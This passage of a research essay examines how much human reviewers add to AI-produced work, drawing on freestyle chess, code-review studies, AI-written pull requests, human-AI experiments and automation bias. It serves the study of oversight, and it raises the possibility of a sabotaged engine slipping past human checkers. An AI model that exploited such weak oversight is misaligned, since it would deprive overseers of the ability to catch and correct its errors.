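Another problem is that the study judges moves by Stockfish, which is itself fallible. If a centaur finds a better move than Stockfish does, the study counts it as a disagreement and possibly an error, while someone who simply copied a good engine would score very well on agreement and contribute nothing. Regan's Stockfish rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, much less than the players had. He compares it to a net that can show which of two lakes has more particles even though most particles slip through. That is a fair defence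 of using it to compare overall quality, but it is most likely to miss the rare moves on which a person saw further than the engine.

Regan and colleagues also converted the quality of the moves into ratings. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% against them.

| Games analysed | Estimated rating, all moves | Estimated rating, moves 1–60 |
|---|---|---|
| Freestyle finals, 2007–08 | 3106 | 3112 |
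| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 2985 | 3056 |
| Engines alone, 2013 | 3083 | 3096 |

The freestyle finalists were 121 rating points ahead of the engines of their day, or 56 if long endgames are excluded. Those leads correspond to expected scores of about 67% and 58%. By 2013, engines playing alone had come within the margin of error of the finalists. The comparison probably overstates the human contribution, since the finalists had come through a qualifier and the best teams used several programs at once.

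### How firmly anyone can date the end

The cleanest test would be a long match between two copies of the same engine on the same hardware, with a person helping one side. Nobody seems to have published such a match. In the freestyle events, centaur teams and the owners of unassisted engines used whatever programs and computers they had.

In a well-documented match in July 2014, the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, helped by the 2008 engine Rybka 3, played four games against Stockfish 5. *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* (Naroditsky, 2014) reports three losses and one draw. Rybka was rated about 240 points below Stockfish, so it would be expected to score 0.8 points in four games on its own. The pair scored 0.5, but four games are far too few to show that Naroditsky made Rybka's play worse. His commentary is more informative than the score because it shows that he went wrong both by following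 the engine and by overriding it. In the second game, he was tired and rushed a move that Rybka had briefly ranked first, which lost a game he would probably have drawn. In the third, he rejected Rybka's correct recommendation and gave Stockfish the initiative. His only draw came from an opening to which Rybka gave a low evaluation. It led to a locked position in which Stockfish shuffled its pieces for 50 moves.

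When people stop improving on an engine's play also depends on how much time they have. In 2013 Cowen summarised the view of players on a computer chess forum. They thought people had added nothing for some time in games of a minute or less. At 90 minutes the best teams had been stronger than engines in 2008, but some players doubted that this was still true. At a day per move, people still helped. Cowen expected that eventually even the most talented players would add nothing or make the play worse.

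Later evidence from time controls of about 90 minutes fits that account. The centaurs' lead in 2014 was too small to distinguish from luck, and a preliminary analysis by Regan and colleagues found that people in that event still made games more forcing but did not seem to improve on the engines' overall quality. In 2017 Ozymandias thought that centaurs were still slightly better, but called the difference "negligible" and said that playing as one was a matter of style rather than strength. People therefore probably stopped adding anything measurable at this speed between 2008 and 2017. The dates are hard to narrow because only one sponsored event took place between the last PAL/CSS tournament and 2014, and its games were too short for a team to work on. In a LessWrong comment, Gwern estimates that the centaur era lasted barely a decade and complains that the tournaments stopped too early.

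Frequent draws make a human advantage even harder to detect. If 90% of games are drawn, it takes about 1,000 games to measure a human and computer team's score to within one percentage point. A ten-team final has 45 games, which gives a margin of nearly five percentage points. A small human advantage could persist for years without showing up in the results.

### Whether people still add anything

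The remaining disagreement is mostly about correspondence chess. Jon Edwards, who won the world championship before the ten-way tie, attributes his success to planning. In an interview quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess?*, he describes spending 38 moves forcing an opponent to advance one pawn by one square, a sequence he believes no computer would have found. Another commenter says this is plausible because an engine that can't search 30 moves ahead has no basis for ranking the first step of such a plan above any other harmless move. In principle, a player who can always play the engine's move also need never do worse than the engine, so a single good idea is enough to do better.

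Edwards did not win that game. A commenter in the same discussion points out that both of his wins in the final came about because of an opponent's mistake in entering a move or withdrawal from the event. The argument from logic assumes that people know when to leave the engine alone and never misclick, but the freestyle events include many counterexamples. Gwern thinks engines were always going to improve until the human partner did more harm than good.

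A final full of draws can't show whether Edwards contributed anything. His plans may be real contributions that a well-equipped opponent can always neutralise, or he may have been choosing among moves that all led to the same draw. The results do rule out a large human advantage that only some players have, since somebody in the 33rd final would have won a game. Entrants could play against an unattended engine to test whether they all add something. Commenters in the LessWrong discussion suggest having 100 players each play a correspondence game against the top three engines, or matching Edwards's setup against a standard engine operated by a novice.

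### How far the analogy goes

Chess is the best-recorded case of a human contribution shrinking towards zero. How much humans added depended on the time they had and the engine they used, and both factors probably matter in research too. A reviewer who adds something in an afternoon may add nothing in two minutes. A 2008 finding that centaurs were stronger than engines alone was out of date by about 2013. Labs now replace their models every few months, so a measurement of what reviewers add could be out of date before the analysis is finished.

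Freestyle chess had a fixed goal, though. Every entrant wanted to win the same game under the same rules, whereas a researcher who abandons one question for another changes what would count as success. The nearest equivalent in chess was choosing an opening or a long-term plan, and human help with these choices seems to have stayed useful for longer than human correction of individual moves. This is weak evidence that redirecting research will stay useful for longer than catching errors. Chess also appears to be a draw with best play, so people have nothing left to add once engines are close to perfect, but research has no known limit of this kind.

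A chess game also ends in a result that both players accept, even if Stockfish misjudged a move, whereas a flawed experiment can end in a published conclusion that everybody believes. Anyone who doubted the value of human and computer teams could let an engine play alone overnight, but a lab can't rerun a year of research without its staff.

The most serious limit is that centaurs were trying to win, whereas a reviewer is partly there to supervise. Nobody needed a person to check whether the engine was pursuing some other goal, and no organiser slipped bad moves into an engine's output to see who would notice, so the record contains no catch rates. By about 2017 people added almost nothing to a strong engine's results, but that doesn't show whether the same people would have spotted a sabotaged engine. Günes, who had a winning move available but believed the engines' evaluation of a draw,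 is one discouraging example.

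## What studies of code review have observed

Code review has left a far larger record than freestyle chess because review tools log who approved each change, what they wrote and how long they took. But a merged change has no final result as a chess game does, so researchers have had to judge reviewers by their comments and by the defects found later.

### What reviewers found when people wrote the code

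*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) compared what people at Microsoft hoped to get from code review with what they got. Bacchelli and Bird watched 17 people from 16 product teams review real changes and interviewed them afterwards. They also surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorted 570 review comments into categories by hand.

Finding defects was the programmers' most popular reason for doing reviews, and 44% ranked it first. Yet only 78 of the comments, or 14%, were about defects. Of those, 65 pointed out logical errors, mostly simple ones such as a case the author had forgotten, while 6 raised high-level problems and 5 raised security problems. The largest category, with 29% of comments, was improvements to working code, such as making it easier to read. The sample included only discussions with at least two comments, so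 it left out changes that reviewers approved without comment.

Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, had already found a similar pattern. Mäntylä attended nine review meetings at a company that makes engineering software and recorded every problem that the reviewers agreed was a departure from good quality. The researchers also collected the results of 23 reviews by groups of students. They counted 388 findings at the company and 371 among the students. After removing false alarms, they divided the defects into functional defects, which can make the program fail when it runs, and evolvability defects, which make the code harder to understand or change. Evolvability defects made up 77% of the company's defects and 85% of the students'.

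The share of functional defects was small partly because the programmers had tested their code before the meetings, so the reviewers saw only the defects that testing had missed. The proportions seem to hold more widely, though. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* classified more than 1,400 changes made during review in two open-source projects and found about three maintainability fixes for every functional one.

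Evolvability defects can slow down later work on a program. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment with two programs that did the same thing, in which programmers took 28% longer to add features to the badly structured one and 36% longer to fix its errors. But they note that finding such defects is pointless if nobody will modify the software again. Labs write many scripts that are used for only one experiment, and most of what reviewers normally find would be of little use in those scripts.

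*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015), a two-page summary of a talk from Microsoft, reported that about 15% of review comments pointed to a possible defect and at least half concerned maintainability. It also reported that reviewing took six hours per developer per week and that the median wait for approval was about 24 hours.

The talk's evidence does not fully support its title. Suppose reviewers write 60 comments on a batch of changes, and 9 of them (15%) identify real errors. The reviewers caught 90% of the errors if the batch contained 10, but only 10% if it contained 90. None of these studies counted the errors that reviewers missed, so their data can't be used to calculate a catch rate.

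Older research on formal inspections, in which people prepare and then go through the code together, gives higher estimates of what review can do. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite a figure that inspections find 60% of all defects in a product. Entropic Thoughts, a blog that disputes the Microsoft talk, cites a rate of roughly one defect per ten minutes during a reviewer's first hour of the day, if the reviewer covers fewer than about 50 lines in that time. These figures are closer to what careful review can achieve than to what an ordinary approval achieves, since clicking approve after two minutes is a different activity.

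### Familiarity, and what reviewers learn

Bacchelli and Bird attributed the shortage of serious findings mainly to the difficulty of understanding somebody else's change. The 873 programmers they surveyed said that finding defects required more understanding than any other purpose of review. Of these programmers, 91% said unfamiliar files took them longer to review, and 82% said people who knew the files gave different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper. One senior developer had seen reviewers comment on formatting and miss security problems in the same code.

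Czerwonka and colleagues measured how quickly reviewers' comments become more useful as they gain familiarity with the code. When reviewers had never worked with a part of the codebase, code authors judged only 33% of their comments useful. By a reviewer's third review of the same part, the figure had risen to about 67%, and by the fourth it matched the project's long-term average.

Reviewing code is also a way of learning it. All but one of the people Bacchelli and Bird interviewed brought up learning as a reason for review, although they weren't asked about it. Code authors learn tools and conventions they didn't know, and reviewers learn how a new feature works and where they could reuse it. Some managers used review to prepare "backup developers" for code that only one or two people understood. Others wanted to make sure nobody could change the software without the team knowing.

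Only 12 of the 570 comments were explicitly about passing on knowledge, because a reviewer can learn a lot from a change without commenting on it.

If a lab hands its routine reviews to AI, its staff lose this practice too. They will tend to review only unusual or dangerous changes, and may not have looked at that part of the codebase for months. The Microsoft figures suggest that this would put them at a serious disadvantage. The figures don't show how fast familiarity fades, which would determine how often people need to review ordinary changes to stay useful on the difficult ones.

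### Defects that appeared after release

Another approach is to see whether code that received less review had more defects later. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, did this for four releases of three open-source projects: Qt, a framework for building applications, and VTK and ITK, toolkits for graphics and image analysis. They treated each directory of code as a component and counted the bugs that developers fixed in it in the six months after release. They used regression to compare components with different amounts of review, adjusting for other known predictors of defects, such as size, earlier defects and the number of occasional contributors.

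Components in which people had reviewed a larger share of the changes tended to have fewer defects, but the relationship was statistically significant in only two of the four releases. Only three releases had enough data to study components in which every change had been reviewed. In all three, components had more defects if more of their changes had gone through without discussion. Approval by the change's author alone and approval faster than 200 lines an hour each predicted defects in one release.

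McIntosh and colleagues summarise these results as up to two extra defects in a component with low review coverage and up to five in one with low participation. Both figures are for extreme cases. The figure of five, for example, applies to components of Qt 5.0.0 in which at least 84% of the changes had been approved only by their own authors. They also rounded every positive prediction up to the next whole number, so a predicted 0.1 defects counts as one.

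Their raw counts show a smaller difference. In Qt 5.0.0, 1,201 of the 1,339 components had review on every change, so most of the components with a later defect (222 of 254) were also fully reviewed. Of the fully reviewed components, 18% had a defect, compared with 23% of the others, and the researchers' test found no significant difference in defect counts between the two groups.

Even a clear difference could have another cause. Qt's serial port code had many defects, and people had reviewed at most 10% of the changes to any of its nine components. Developers had begun that code in an experimental area with lax rules, before Qt adopted its current review tool. McIntosh and colleagues think the lack of review may have led to the defects, but experimental code may also have more defects whether or not anyone reviews it. *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh,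 Kamei and colleagues, 2015), a follow-up on the same projects, found that reviewers' expertise was also linked to quality, which fits with what Microsoft's developers said about familiarity.

### Review since agents began writing code

The largest study of review in AI projects appears in Bodkin and colleagues' October 2026 paper proposing comprehension audits. They examined merged pull requests in 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI, comparing October 2025 to June 2026 with the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were widely used. A pull request counted as reviewed if somebody other than its author submitted a formal review within eight weeks.

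To identify AI-written changes, the researchers looked for signatures that coding tools leave in the code's history, agent accounts, and standard names that some tools give their work. By the second quarter of 2026, these traces appeared in 17% of pull requests. Many tools leave no trace, so the group without detected AI use certainly includes some AI-written code, which makes the groups harder to compare.

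| Merged pull requests | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed by a person, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| AI use detected | none found | 71% | none found | 1.4 |
| Very high-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

People reviewed roughly 80% of the changes without detected AI use throughout the study. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when repositories are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of pull requests. With that weighting, both rates were 78% in June 2026. The gap therefore seems to come from repositories that merge many changes per contributor, rather than from reviewers everywhere giving AI-written changes less attention.

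The biggest drop was among 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and fewer than 30% in most months of 2026. The decline was smaller in repositories that were active throughout the study, where the rate was about 40%. Bodkin and colleagues chose the 42 accounts by volume alone and did not check how much of their work came from AI.

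These accounts' share of merged pull requests also grew from 5% to 15%. According to the study's monthly counts, people reviewed 76% of all merged pull requests in early 2024 and 68% in June 2026. Without the high-volume accounts, people reviewed 77% in both periods. Almost all of the decline therefore came from a few dozen very productive accounts, and an average over ordinary contributors would not have shown it.

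By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-written changes, and 46% as many on other changes, as they had on changes in early 2024. Bodkin and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that reviewers are paying less attention.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar change inside one company. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured by merged pull requests, within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and AI had written about 90% of them.

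The number of pull requests at the company tripled, while the number of people who reviewed them grew by half. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Silent approvals, in which a person approves without writing anything, therefore grew from 56% to 69% of the pull requests that people reviewed.

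People commented on more pull requests than before, even though the share they commented on fell from 39% to 21%, because the total had tripled. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month while silently approving twice as many changes. The team seems to have had a fixed amount of time for careful reading and a growing number of changes to approve. The slowest tenth of the changes that got a written human review took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, up from about 63 before the surge. The company kept up by letting more changes bypass its human reviewers.

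Even so, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier one fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but they don't rule out slower or less visible damage. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for pull requests overall. The researchers couldn't tell whether those fixes repaired old defects or new ones.

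Open-source projects may give the least scrutiny to the changes that need it most. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI were closed without any explicit review. About two-thirds of these came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing. These outsiders waited longer than core members to merge changes made without AI, but projects approved their AI-assisted changes faster than those of core members and with less scrutiny. If an outsider relies on an agent and a maintainer relies on the outsider, they could easily merge a change that neither understands. However, the same pattern would appear if outsiders mainly used AI for small, safe tasks.

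### Why activity doesn't measure contribution

At the company that He and colleagues studied, people read less of the code, AI reviewers read more, and nothing obvious went wrong. As in the earlier example of 1,000 changes, either better AI or a lapse in human review could produce figures like these.

Reverts are an especially weak test because a team undoes a change only after somebody notices that it is wrong. A team that no longer understands its code may therefore undo fewer changes. The faulty duplicate filter from the earlier example would never have appeared in these statistics, because the team believed the experiment's result. Even when people notice an error, they may ask an agent to fix it in a new pull request instead of undoing the old one.

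Comparing reviewed code with unreviewed code can also make review look harmful. Suppose a team's 100 risky changes contain 20 errors and its 900 routine changes contain 9. Reviewers read only the risky changes and catch half of their errors. Ten errors remain in the 100 reviewed changes and 9 in the 900 unreviewed ones, so the reviewed code has about ten times the error rate, even though review removed about a third of all the errors. Researchers can adjust for the size of a change and for who wrote it, as He and colleagues did, but reviewers may choose what to read closely for reasons that aren't recorded in any database.

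A comment doesn't necessarily change anything important, either. At He's company, changes labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge, but went through no more rounds of revision. The reviewers may have been asking questions to understand the code, which could be valuable, or raising points the author could ignore.

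A reviewer who approves without comment may also have read carefully for an hour and found nothing. AI reviewers can take over the easy comments about style and forgotten cases, which made up much of what people wrote in the older studies. People would then comment less often while paying just as much attention to the problems that only they notice.

Comments per thousand lines also fell partly because pull requests grew. Based on the monthly totals that Bodkin and colleagues published, the average reviewed pull request without detected AI use grew from about 370 changed lines in early 2024 to 600 in June 2026. The average AI-written one had 770. Even if reviewers had written as many comments on each pull request as before, the number per line would have dropped sharply.

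Counting comments per pull request removes that effect. Reviewers wrote about 1.45 inline comments per reviewed pull request in early 2024 and about 1.1 in June 2026, whether or not the study had detected AI use. That is a decline of about a quarter, compared with more than half when counted per line. Neither figure is the correct one. A longer change has more places for errors, so a reviewer who writes the same number of comments on twice as much code may well be missing more. But some of the extra lines could be in generated files that nobody needs to read, which the study counted in full.

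### Natural experiments that would do better

Without a controlled trial, researchers who want to learn what review contributes need an event that changes how much review some code gets for reasons unrelated to the code's risk. Studies of AI reviewers have come closer to this than studies of human reviewers. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) compares open-source projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot Reviewer with projects that had not. After adoption, maintainers dealt with about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests.

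Adoption also changed what was submitted for review. Submissions from people rose at first and then fell below those of the comparison group, while automated accounts sent more and larger changes. A before-and-after comparison within one project would mix these effects together. The study measures workload rather than errors, and the projects chose whether to adopt the tool, so it is more useful as a model for study design than as evidence about human review.

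A company that stops requiring human approval could provide much better evidence. The company in He's study began to approve some changes automatically towards its end. If a company dropped the requirement for one group of teams in March and for another in September, and chose the order for administrative reasons, researchers could compare the errors that escaped from each group between those months. The comparison would be invalid if the order depended on which teams had the safest code.

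A size limit would also work. Suppose a company automatically approves changes of fewer than 50 lines and sends longer ones to a person. Changes of 48 and 52 lines should be about equally risky, so a jump in escaped errors just below the limit would be due to the missing review. Engineers might split their work to stay under the limit, but researchers could detect that from an unusual number of 49-line changes. The result would apply only to changes of about that size, and the worst errors may be in much larger ones.

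Many teams assign reviewers by rota, so chance decides whether a change goes to a thorough reviewer or a lenient one. Researchers could follow the changes each kind of reviewer approved to measure how much a thorough reviewer adds over a lenient one. This comparison would understate the value of having a reviewer at all if even lenient reviewers catch the worst errors.

The way researchers find escaped errors can bias any of these designs. Two people know a reviewed change well, while perhaps nobody knows an unreviewed one, so users and colleagues may discover more of the errors in reviewed code because someone there can recognise them. To avoid this bias, independent experts would have to inspect samples from both groups with equal care, without knowing which changes had been reviewed.

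They would also need a lot of changes. In the earlier example of a lab that merges 1,000 changes a month, 10 serious errors per 1,000 would escape without human review and 7 with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, they would need about 15,000 changes in each group, even if they eventually found every error. He's company opened about 7,000 pull requests a month on average, so it could have run the comparison in a little over four months. With the better AI in the same example, only 1 error per 1,000 reaches the reviewer and 0.7 escape. The researchers would then need about 150,000 changes in each group, which would take the company three and a half years.

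## Controlled experiments on people checking AI

An experiment doesn't need thousands of changes, because researchers can insert as many errors as they like, choose at random who reviews what, and know every right answer beforehand. The work is more artificial, but researchers can count the errors that reviewers missed.

### People alone, AI alone, and both together

The most informative design gives the same tasks to three groups, called arms: people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. The people's marginal contribution is the joint score minus the score of AI alone. Subtracting the score of people alone instead gives what the AI adds.

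The two differences can even have opposite signs. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. Two of them came out very differently:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Gain over people alone | Gain over AI alone |
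|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +17 points |

The people made the AI's answers about hotel reviews worse. Without the AI-alone arm, both tasks would look like successes, and the hotel-review task would look like the bigger one.

When a question has only two possible answers, the person's contribution has two parts:

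gain over AI alone = (share the AI gets wrong × share of those that the person corrects) − (share the AI gets right × share of those that the person spoils)

If an AI is right 73% of the time, a person checking its answers improves accuracy only by correcting wrong answers at more than 2.7 times the rate at which they spoil right ones. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the ratio has to exceed 99, so someone who overturns just 2% of its right answers lowers accuracy even if they correct every error. Mistaken rejections do less harm in code review, where sending back a good change usually leads to a discussion rather than a wrong result.

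For AI research, Chan and colleagues propose running all three arms on the tasks that labs already use to test their models. Labs should decide in advance whether people in the joint arm may review the AI's output, redirect its approach, supply context or take over part of the task. How to interpret the result depends on these permissions, so a lab could run several joint arms that differ in one permission. If people who may only review the finished pull request do no better than the AI alone, but people who may also change the plan do better, then people are contributing by redirecting the AI's approach.

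Chan and colleagues list other limits. The gap depends on the participants' expertise and on the tasks, since vague, long problems favour joint work and well-defined ones favour AI alone. Human performance is hard to reproduce, so a smaller gap this year than last could just mean that different people took part. Recruiting skilled researchers for the human arms is expensive, though a lab that already has human scores for a task can add the AI-alone arm for very little.

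### What the pooled experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. To put the comparisons on a common scale, they divided each difference in average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than people or AI alone, whichever did better.

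The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task alone. Where people were better, the combination beat them by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone, so the people's marginal contribution was −0.54. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as a reviewer does. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule it.

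Most of that AI was not generative and is now old. The same three researchers have since built a system in which AI agents find the papers, extract the numbers and repeat the analysis as new studies appear. Their October 2026 results, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), cover 420 papers, all on generative AI and almost none in the earlier set. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Leaving out the most unusual experiments shrinks that loss to 0.20.

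Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the new analysis tested the AI alone, so the rest could not have measured what the people added. The results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular task, and the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to be about models that labs have already replaced. For these reasons, −0.35 is not a sound estimate for code review at Anthropic. The safer conclusion is that giving a person the final say doesn't automatically improve the work of a stronger AI, and that this remained true after the kind of AI changed completely.

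People in these experiments may also have had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examines the papers behind the 2024 analysis and finds that most gave participants no feedback on whether their answers were right. Experiments with feedback had somewhat better joint results. When the AI explained its answers, people and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone if people also got feedback, and worse if they didn't. These comparisons are between different experiments, so other differences between them could explain the results. A lab's reviewers also mostly work without feedback, because they can't learn from escaped defects that haven't been found.

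### Reviewers and inserted bugs

The best-known experiment on inserted bugs comes from OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. It also gave them access to an AI critic and asked them to check that the critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

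Contractors from the same pool then reviewed the code. They had a median of five years' experience programming in Python, could run the code and look things up, and typically spent 50 minutes on each example. Some worked unaided. Others started with a review they could edit, written by CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI had trained to criticise code. Raters who didn't know who had written each review judged whether it mentioned the inserted bug.

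CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the bugs than unaided contractors did. The researchers attributed this mainly to the contractors writing shorter reviews, and secondarily to their not knowing particular code libraries. Adding contractors to CriticGPT hardly changed how many bugs were caught, but it reduced the number of reported bugs that didn't exist. The contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own.

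Inserted bugs are not a random sample of an AI's mistakes. McAleese and colleagues also used bugs that human raters had found in ChatGPT's real output, but those were easier for people to spot because someone had already found them. Neither set represents the natural errors that everybody misses. CriticGPT found hundreds of such errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless".

AI reviewers have since improved so much that they leave people very few simple inserted bugs to catch. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (November 2026), AI reviewers accepted only about 1% of the buggy programs in a set of benchmark tasks. If 100 of 1,000 submissions are buggy, the reported rates imply that an AI reviewer asked only for a verdict would reject 99 of the buggy programs and 33 of the correct ones. A person checking its decisions would have one buggy program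 left to find among the 868 accepted, and 33 correct programs to rescue. Asking the AI to explain its verdict and propose a fix gives the person more information, but raises the number of correct programs rejected to 53.

A human reviewer may still have an advantage when the error depends on something that isn't in the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested Claude on two sets of five Python functions, each function containing one bug. In the set with ordinary bugs, Claude found every one in every run. In the other set, the code was wrong only by the conventions of a field such as insurance, tax or aviation maintenance, and the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the function. One function used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between known points. In all five runs, Claude flagged how the data was sorted but called the implementation correct.

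Labs have conventions like this too, such as which datasets nobody may train on, and people who know them could catch what the AI misses. Five functions are far too few to estimate how often that would happen. The experiment also had no human reviewers, so it showed that the AI lacked some knowledge but didn't test whether people would have supplied it.

With real research, nobody knows all the errors in advance. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists judge human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Some were impressed that the AI reviewers had read the papers' code, which they thought human reviewers would not have opened. One said an AI reviewer had found a problem that, if real, meant "basically the core data reported in this paper is wrong". But another scientist who agreed with an AI's criticism admitted not having read all the code,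 and a third had used Claude Code to check the AI's claims. If experts need AI to decide whether an AI reviewer is right, their verdict is not an independent measure of what they or the AI reviewer missed.

Asking reviewers what they prefer avoids this problem but doesn't measure how many errors they catch, and they could well prefer a workflow in which they catch fewer. In a field experiment at WirelessCar Sweden, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) found that developers generally preferred to start from an AI-written review, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

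### Automation bias

Starting from the AI's review may change what a person looks for. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated cues instead of actively seeking and weighing information. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) distinguishes two kinds of error that result from it. These are omission errors, in which a person fails to notice a problem because the machine didn't report it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine. A code reviewer who assumes that a change is fine because the AI reviewer left no comments risks an omission error.

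*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. In simulated flights, they tracked a target with a joystick, watched four gauges and followed their position on a map. Over eight flights, 100 events required a response. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

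Of the six events the aid did not announce, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Yet they did better overall than students without it, because the aid helped with everything else.

Skitka did not test the aid alone, but a program that simply carried out the aid's instructions would have handled 88 events correctly and failed at 12.

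| Correct responses | People alone | Aid alone (calculated) | People with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gives the right instruction (88 events) | 71.9 | 88 | 83.0 |
| Aid is silent or wrong (12 events) | 11.8 | 0 | 5.6 |
| All 100 events | 83.7 | 88 | 88.7 |

Out of every 100 events, the students caught 5.6 of the 12 that the aid got wrong but failed on 5.0 of the 88 it got right, a net gain of 0.6 events. This may overstate their contribution, because any reaction to an unannounced event, right or wrong, counted as noticing it.

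In the people-alone arm, students noticed nearly all of the events that students with the aid missed, so those with the aid probably could have seen them but weren't looking. They didn't overrate the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. A lab that measured its reviewers' catch rate on code without AI comments, and assumed the same rate on code with AI comments, could be badly wrong. The aid raised the covariance in the formula for two checkers, because people began to miss the events it missed.

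People can become less likely to correct work simply because they know a machine did it. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a score that was deliberately too harsh or too lenient, labelled at random as coming from a person or from AI. More than 1,300 teachers took part, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, and they were significantly less likely to correct a harsh score if they believed AI had given it. Only the label differed between the groups, so the quality of the work can't explain the difference. In another experiment, reported in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), people were less likely to adjust a recommendation from an algorithm than a nearly identical one from a person. Reviewers at a lab where AI writes most of the code see the AI label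 almost every time.

### Whether accountability helps

Holding reviewers responsible may improve their checking, but the evidence is mixed. In simulated flights with automated aids, Mosier and colleagues found that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the aids checked them more and made fewer errors. However, in a report on pilots in computerised cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling pilots they were accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Only the pilots who said they felt accountable did better, and they may already have been more conscientious.

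Thirty years later, Le and Kunz (2026), in *When humans stop thinking*, tested the idea with 1,370 participants in six experiments on service work. In the first, participants played marketing agency employees and checked four AI-written posts for a clothing shop against a short list of facts. Two posts were wrong, including one that gave the opening hours as 24/7. Half were told to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. The others were told that basic checks were enough and that no manager would look.

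People who felt less accountable scored higher on a measure of complacency. Each extra point was associated with about 1.6 to 1.75 times the odds of accepting a wrong post, but had no clear association with accepting correct posts. A second experiment, with 160 retail workers and an AI-written summary of customer feedback, gave a similar result.

The marketing experiment is weaker evidence for new rules than it first appears. Le and Kunz relate mistakes to how accountable people said they felt, rather than to the instructions they were randomly given. Those instructions raised that feeling only from 5.63 to 6.07 on a seven-point scale. The study therefore has much the same weakness as the work on pilots, because careful people may both feel responsible and check more.

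In Le and Kunz's later experiments, complacent participants were less inclined to follow wrong AI output if they had to answer for the result than if they had to answer for following the procedure. A lab that requires a checklist holds reviewers accountable for procedure, and a reviewer can complete the checklist without understanding the change. Complacency also reduced participants' willingness to oversee AI more when their tasks depended on one another's. Adding a second approver could have the same drawback. behavioralengineer's *Human in the loop needs attention in the loop* cites a monitoring study in which pairs without individual feedback detected fewer automation failures than people working alone.

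### When errors become rare

Even a reviewer who feels responsible and ignores the AI's opinion may miss errors because they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported this low-prevalence effect in 2005, in the image-search experiment described earlier. Volunteers looking for tools missed 16% of them when 10% of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. The rate is also 1% in the earlier example of a lab that merges 1,000 changes a month, where 10 serious errors reach the human reviewer.

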